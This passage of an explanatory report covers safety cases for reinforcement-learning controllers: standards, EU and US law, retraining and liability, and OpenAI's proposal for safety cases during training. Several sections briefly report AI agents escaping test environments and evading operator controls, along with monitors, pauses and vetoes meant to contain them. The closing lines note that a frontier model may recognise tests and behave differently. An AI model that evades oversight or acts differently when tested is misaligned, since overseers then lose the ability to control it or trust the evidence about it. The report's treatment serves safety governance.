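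AMLAS-RL exposed a weakness that the internal tests had missed because the verification team thought of starting the vehicle near the obstacle. A less imaginative team could have followed all six stages and approved the policy. One example without a comparison group can't show whether teams that use the method find more faults than teams that don't.

### Technical standards

A company seldom has to invent its safety argument from nothing, because technical standards already cover parts of it. The main ones deal with different questions:

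| Question | Standard | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Will a protective system work when the plant needs it? | IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 |
| Can a vehicle cause harm although nothing has broken? | ISO 21448 | 2022 |
| How should a car maker develop and check AI components? | ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 |
| Does the safety case for an autonomous vehicle cover enough? | UL 4600 | Third, 2023 |
| How can AI work in or beside a safety function? | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 |

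IEC 61508 covers functional safety, meaning protection that depends on electrical or programmable equipment working correctly. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. At level 2, a cut-out that has to act no more than once a year may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 of the times it is needed. If it has to act more often, the standard limits its dangerous failures per hour instead. A learned policy that keeps pushing a boiler towards its limit can therefore change the requirements for the cut-out, even if the cut-out itself hasn't changed.

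IEC 61508 is hard to apply to the policy's software. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to particular lines of code and check that tests have run every line. A neural network runs nearly all its code for every input, so a single test can meet the coverage requirement while showing almost nothing about how the policy behaves. The 2010 edition also recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. Many plants can avoid these problems by leaving the policy out of the safety function and applying the standard to a conventional interlock.

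ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. Waymo's school-bus recall is an example, since the cars' sensors and computers were working but the software handled the situation incorrectly. Under the standard, engineers should search for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and reduce the number that remain unknown. This is harder with a learned policy, because its own earlier actions can create conditions that nobody listed.

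ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification with a lower status than a full international standard, extends safety engineering for road vehicles to AI components. Much of its guidance on data suits a camera system trained on labelled images, so a reinforcement-learning team has to adapt it to simulators and rewards, as Imrie and colleagues did with AMLAS. UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists the subjects the case must address, but sets no minimum level of driving performance for the vehicle. A developer can cover every subject and still have weak evidence for some of them.

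ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more relevant to a plant operator. It distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function, AI that could only affect one, and AI that is completely separated from one. A boiler policy with an independent cut-out usually belongs to the second group. TR 5469 is a technical report with no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a specification, TS 22440, that would add some. Because editions change, a contract that refers to any of these standards should name the edition.

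### What EU law requires

Standards are mostly voluntary, but laws can give them legal weight. In the EU, a maker that follows a harmonised standard, one developed at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, benefits from a presumption that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements. Four sets of rules matter most for learned controllers:

| Rules | Apply from | Relevance |
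|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Injuries caused by defective products, including software |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Machines and their safety components, including software |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Includes some controllers in critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, AI built into certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Medical devices, for example |

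An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's dates. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to publish the standards that companies will rely on.

The Machinery Regulation requires a maker to assess a machine's risks before selling it. If the machine's behaviour will evolve through learning, the assessment must include the hazards that the maker can foresee from that evolution. An outside body must also assess machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that carry out a safety function. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* treats this as the dividing line for industrial equipment. A policy that only chooses set points, with conventional interlocks around it, would normally fall outside this rule. The quoted phrase clearly covers a safety component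 that keeps learning in use. It is less clear whether it covers one that the maker froze before sale, so the maker of such a component should settle the point with the assessment body early.

The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so requirements for AI in machines will come through machinery law. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, quotes the amendment's recital on this move, and Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply to machinery directly. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) still lists machinery among the products that must comply by August 2028, but the recital is the better guide because it is part of the amendment itself.

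Industry and unions disagree about this move. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a technology trade association's statement, claims that the move saves a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in its first year by ending double assessments. The trade-union federation industriAll Europe objects that dangerous machines no longer automatically fall under the strictest AI safety duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the new arrangement is supposed to keep an equivalent level of protection. The detailed requirements will determine whether it does. Meanwhile, the firm advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.

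The December 2027 date matters to some operators of heating, gas, water and electricity networks. A learned controller that serves as a safety component in such a network can count as high-risk, while the controller of a boiler that heats one factory would probably not be covered. The provider of a high-risk controller, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and design it for human oversight. The deployer, the company that uses it, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep the logs.

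Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injuries and damage to property, unless the property is used only for business, so if a learned controller spoils a wholesaler's food, the wholesaler has to rely on its contract with the controller's supplier.

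A safety case can help a company defend such a claim, since it records why the company thought the product safe. It can also record a risk that the company knew about and left in place. That may tempt lawyers to keep doubts out of the document, which would make it less useful to the engineers.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act. Its rules vary by sector, and regulators often apply them after a product is on sale. For example, car makers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator can investigate and seek a recall when a defect appears. People injured by a product usually sue under state law.

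Federal guidance on AI training is voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices from three federal agencies for when an AI agent evades its operator's controls during training or testing. One is to confirm that the agent is contained before letting it resume work.

OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Its separate proposal for international technical standards would not automatically create licences or require approval before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A standard for measuring a model's abilities makes results easier to compare but does not give anyone the power to stop a release.

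### Approval after retraining

A safety case covers a particular policy, with particular safeguards, in a stated operating domain, so retraining the policy can make the case out of date. Repeating the whole assessment after each change may be practical for a cooling policy that changes every few months, but not for the chiller controller at the Trane sites, which retrained its networks every day, or for a coding agent that changes every five hours.

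One way to regulate a system that keeps learning is to assess its planned changes in advance. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A system that keeps learning doesn't need one for changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a similar "predetermined change control plan" for medical devices that contain AI.

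For a boiler, such a plan might permit monthly retraining on new logs, provided the inputs, outputs and reward stay the same. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, and the operator would keep the previous version ready. The 83 °C setting and the mechanical cut-out would not change. Giving the policy control of an additional valve would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

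The plan depends on how good its tests are. Waymo tested its correction for school buses before installing it, but regulators later opened an investigation into whether it had worked. The argument for the boiler's temperature limit doesn't depend on the policy, so it still holds after retraining, provided the new version doesn't rely on the fallback much more often. A safety case based on the policy's own behaviour, like the one for the delivery vehicle, loses its main evidence at every update.

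Retraining can also change who is legally responsible. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine then needs additional protective measures. A company that retrains a purchased policy in-house could meet this test without realizing it. The regulation also requires that records of the safety software versions installed after sale remain available for five years. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer stays liable for defects caused by updates within its control, and courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective.

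### Who is responsible for what

A learned controller may involve a simulator vendor, a model developer, an integrator that installs the policy in the plant, and the plant's operator, and each has information the others need. The vendor knows what its simulator leaves out, and the developer knows which conditions the policy was trained under. The integrator measures the delays between the policy, its safeguards and the equipment. The operator is the first to learn that the factory has added a shift or that a thermometer has drifted.

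Suppose a boiler overheats and injures a worker because the simulator treated the water in the tank as evenly mixed. The simulator's vendor mentioned this simplification in the manual, but the developer didn't pass it on. The integrator therefore installed a single thermometer at the bottom of the tank, where the water was coolest, and the operator ignored two odd readings. The vendor, developer, integrator and operator could each have prevented the accident, but none of them had all the relevant information.

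The law divides responsibility by role, and one company can have several roles. The worker could claim against the boiler's manufacturer and against the maker of a defective component, which can be software. The operator has separate duties as an employer. The simulator vendor's position is less clear, because its product helped to create the policy but isn't part of the boiler, so a court might not treat it as a component. A digital twin that runs alongside the boiler and feeds data to the policy is more likely to count as one.

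Contracts have to cover what the law does not specify. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with most suppliers of tools and components about the information those suppliers will share. Other buyers can ask for the same kind of agreement. The most useful items to include are the range of conditions in which the vendor validated the simulator, what the simulator is known to leave out, the tests that the policy failed, and the names of the people who can stop the policy.

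A buyer can't simply adopt the safety case of a company further up the supply chain. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to apply the method to the most capable AI systems, makes the developers of those systems responsible for the safety case and excludes companies that build products on them. A firm that connects a language-model agent to its payment system therefore needs its own argument about what the agent can access in that system.

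### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases usually support the release or use of a finished product. After agents escaped from their test environments in 2026, OpenAI proposed applying them to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

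The proposal covers training the model, containing it and monitoring its actions. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a newly discovered flaw could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI has to activate a plan to pause every affected run. It would also keep records that agents can't alter, give auditors access and publish the results of investigations into serious incidents.

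The automatic pause might not have stopped the run that led to the Hugging Face breach, because staff responded to an alert in June but let the run continue. The veto and the dissent report are more relevant to that kind of error, but everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not the later use of the model.

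The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the proposal is far better than existing practice but doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on lists of known risks. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. Counting blocked attempts would be easy, and it would be valuable because they are much more common than successful ones and give earlier warning.

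OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported on 18 November that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Twelve days later, it proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on how reliably developers can monitor a model. These are the company's own accounts of its rules, so outsiders would need to see a completed safety case, preferably one that led to a refusal, to judge how strictly OpenAI applies them.

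### Criticism of safety cases

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the plane was already safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases are generally prone to this problem, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence when they should be looking for ways it could fail.

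Haddon-Cave wanted to improve safety cases rather than abandon them, and recommended shorter documents that the people who operate the equipment can understand and use. A separate verification team or a compulsory dissent report also addresses Leveson's objection, if the critics have enough time and information and can block a release. Critics are less likely to help if they share the assumptions behind the safety case. For example, a second engineer who also believes that the tank is evenly mixed will approve the same faulty argument.

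Another objection is that nobody can list every way in which a complex learned system might fail. Researchers at Anthropic, who have published outlines of possible safety cases, accept that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. They aim for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. But that limit would cover only the failures included in the argument. Engineers can measure most of the relevant quantities for the boiler and add an independent cut-out in case they have missed something. The evidence for a frontier model is less reliable, however long the safety case, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.
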